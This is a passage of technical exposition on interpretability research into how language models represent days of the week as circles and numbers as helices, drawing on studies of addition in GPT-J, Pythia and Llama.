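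The dot product alone is a poor estimate of that yes/no value. If the days are equally common, the best linear function of the two coordinates explains only a third of the variance of "is Tuesday". By the strict definition, the position on the circle is linearly accessible, but the seven yes/no features are not. The same difference between separating a feature with a threshold and recovering its value arose with packed bits.

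Whether the neuron's threshold works also depends on how strongly the day is present. Engels and colleagues found that the radius of the circle varies with intensity. At an intensity of 1.4, Monday gives Tuesday's reader 1.4 × 0.62 = 0.87, which is above the threshold. The unembedding avoids this problem because it compares the readings for all seven days. If each day's row of the unembedding matrix points towards that day, the correct day gets the highest logit at any intensity. Similarly, Engels and colleagues found that when they moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, the model treated the angle as the day.

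Attention values can also carry the circle. In the patching experiments of Engels and colleagues, information about the day moved from the day's token to the last token in layers 15 to 17. A head can do this by copying two coordinates, without identifying which day they represent.

Circular features therefore contradict the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but not the claim that readers read features linearly. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Onion codes are different because their symbols share a subspace, and the reader has to remove one symbol before it can identify the next.

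A circle may also reflect the data more than the reader. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports that the months form a circle even without a neural network, in a standard linear analysis of which month names occur together in Wikipedia passages.

### Addition with a helix

A circle is harder to read when it has more points. The highest competing reading is 0.87 for 12 months and 0.998 for 100 numbers. Language models seem to deal with this by using several circles at once.

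Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. The models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent of the problems correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the stream at a number's token is approximately a sum of nine fixed vectors. One is multiplied by the number a itself, and the others by

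cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

This shape is called a generalised helix because it combines circles with a line. It bends as *a* increases, but it is still a linear representation of nine quantities that depend on *a*.

To test the helix, they ran a model on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number's token with the helix's value for the right number. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activation and 3.09 for a fit based on powers of the number. However, the helix did worse than a general-purpose linear compression with the same number of dimensions on three of five other tasks, including integer division by 5.

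The extra circles make numbers easier to isolate. No single threshold can pick out 50 on a line, because 49 and 51 lie on either side of it. A threshold can pick it out on a circle with a period of 100, but the gap between 50 and its neighbours is only 0.002. Adding the circle with a period of 10 gives a total of 2 for the right number and at most 1.81 for any other, so the gap is almost 100 times larger. The circle with a period of 2 lets a dot product separate even numbers from odd ones, since cos(πa) is 1 when a is even and −1 when a is odd.

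In principle, a model could add two numbers using the line alone, by summing their positions on it. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that models use the circles because they are more accurate, and their preliminary results suggest that noise would make GPT-J considerably less accurate if it relied on the line. If so, models use extra dimensions to tolerate error, which is the opposite of packing several bits into one number.

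### How the model uses the helix

In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into the logits for the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name taken from earlier work on small transformers, because it adds two numbers by adding two angles.

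For example, on the circle with a period of 10, the number 4 is at 144 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. Their angles add up to 468 degrees, which is 108 degrees past one full turn. This is the position of 3, the last digit of 4 + 9 = 13.

Linear reading provides the ingredients for this calculation but cannot carry it out, because

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b,

where a and b now stand for the two angles. Each cosine and sine is accessible to a dot product, but their products are not. An MLP has to compute the products, and it can then write the result to the stream as a new helix, which later MLPs read with dot products again.

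The evidence for linear reading comes from the neurons' inputs before the activation function, which are dot products with the stream. If the stream holds helices, these inputs should be sums of waves in a, b and a + b with the helices' periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the most influential 1 percent of GPT-J's neurons, which were enough to solve 80 percent of the problems. Replacing their inputs with fitted waves kept about 75 percent of the performance. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 mainly read a and b, while those in later layers mainly read a + b.

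How the earlier neurons multiply the readings remains unknown. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses identities like the one above, but they could not isolate this computation.

The helix for a + b had less influence on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, though one might expect the Clock algorithm to be easiest to find there because Llama's gated MLP units can multiply two readings directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the gated units may explain this. Perhaps these units do more of the calculation without first writing a complete helix for the sum. Testing this would require a close study of Llama's neurons, but Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on GPT-J because its simpler MLPs are easier to interpret.
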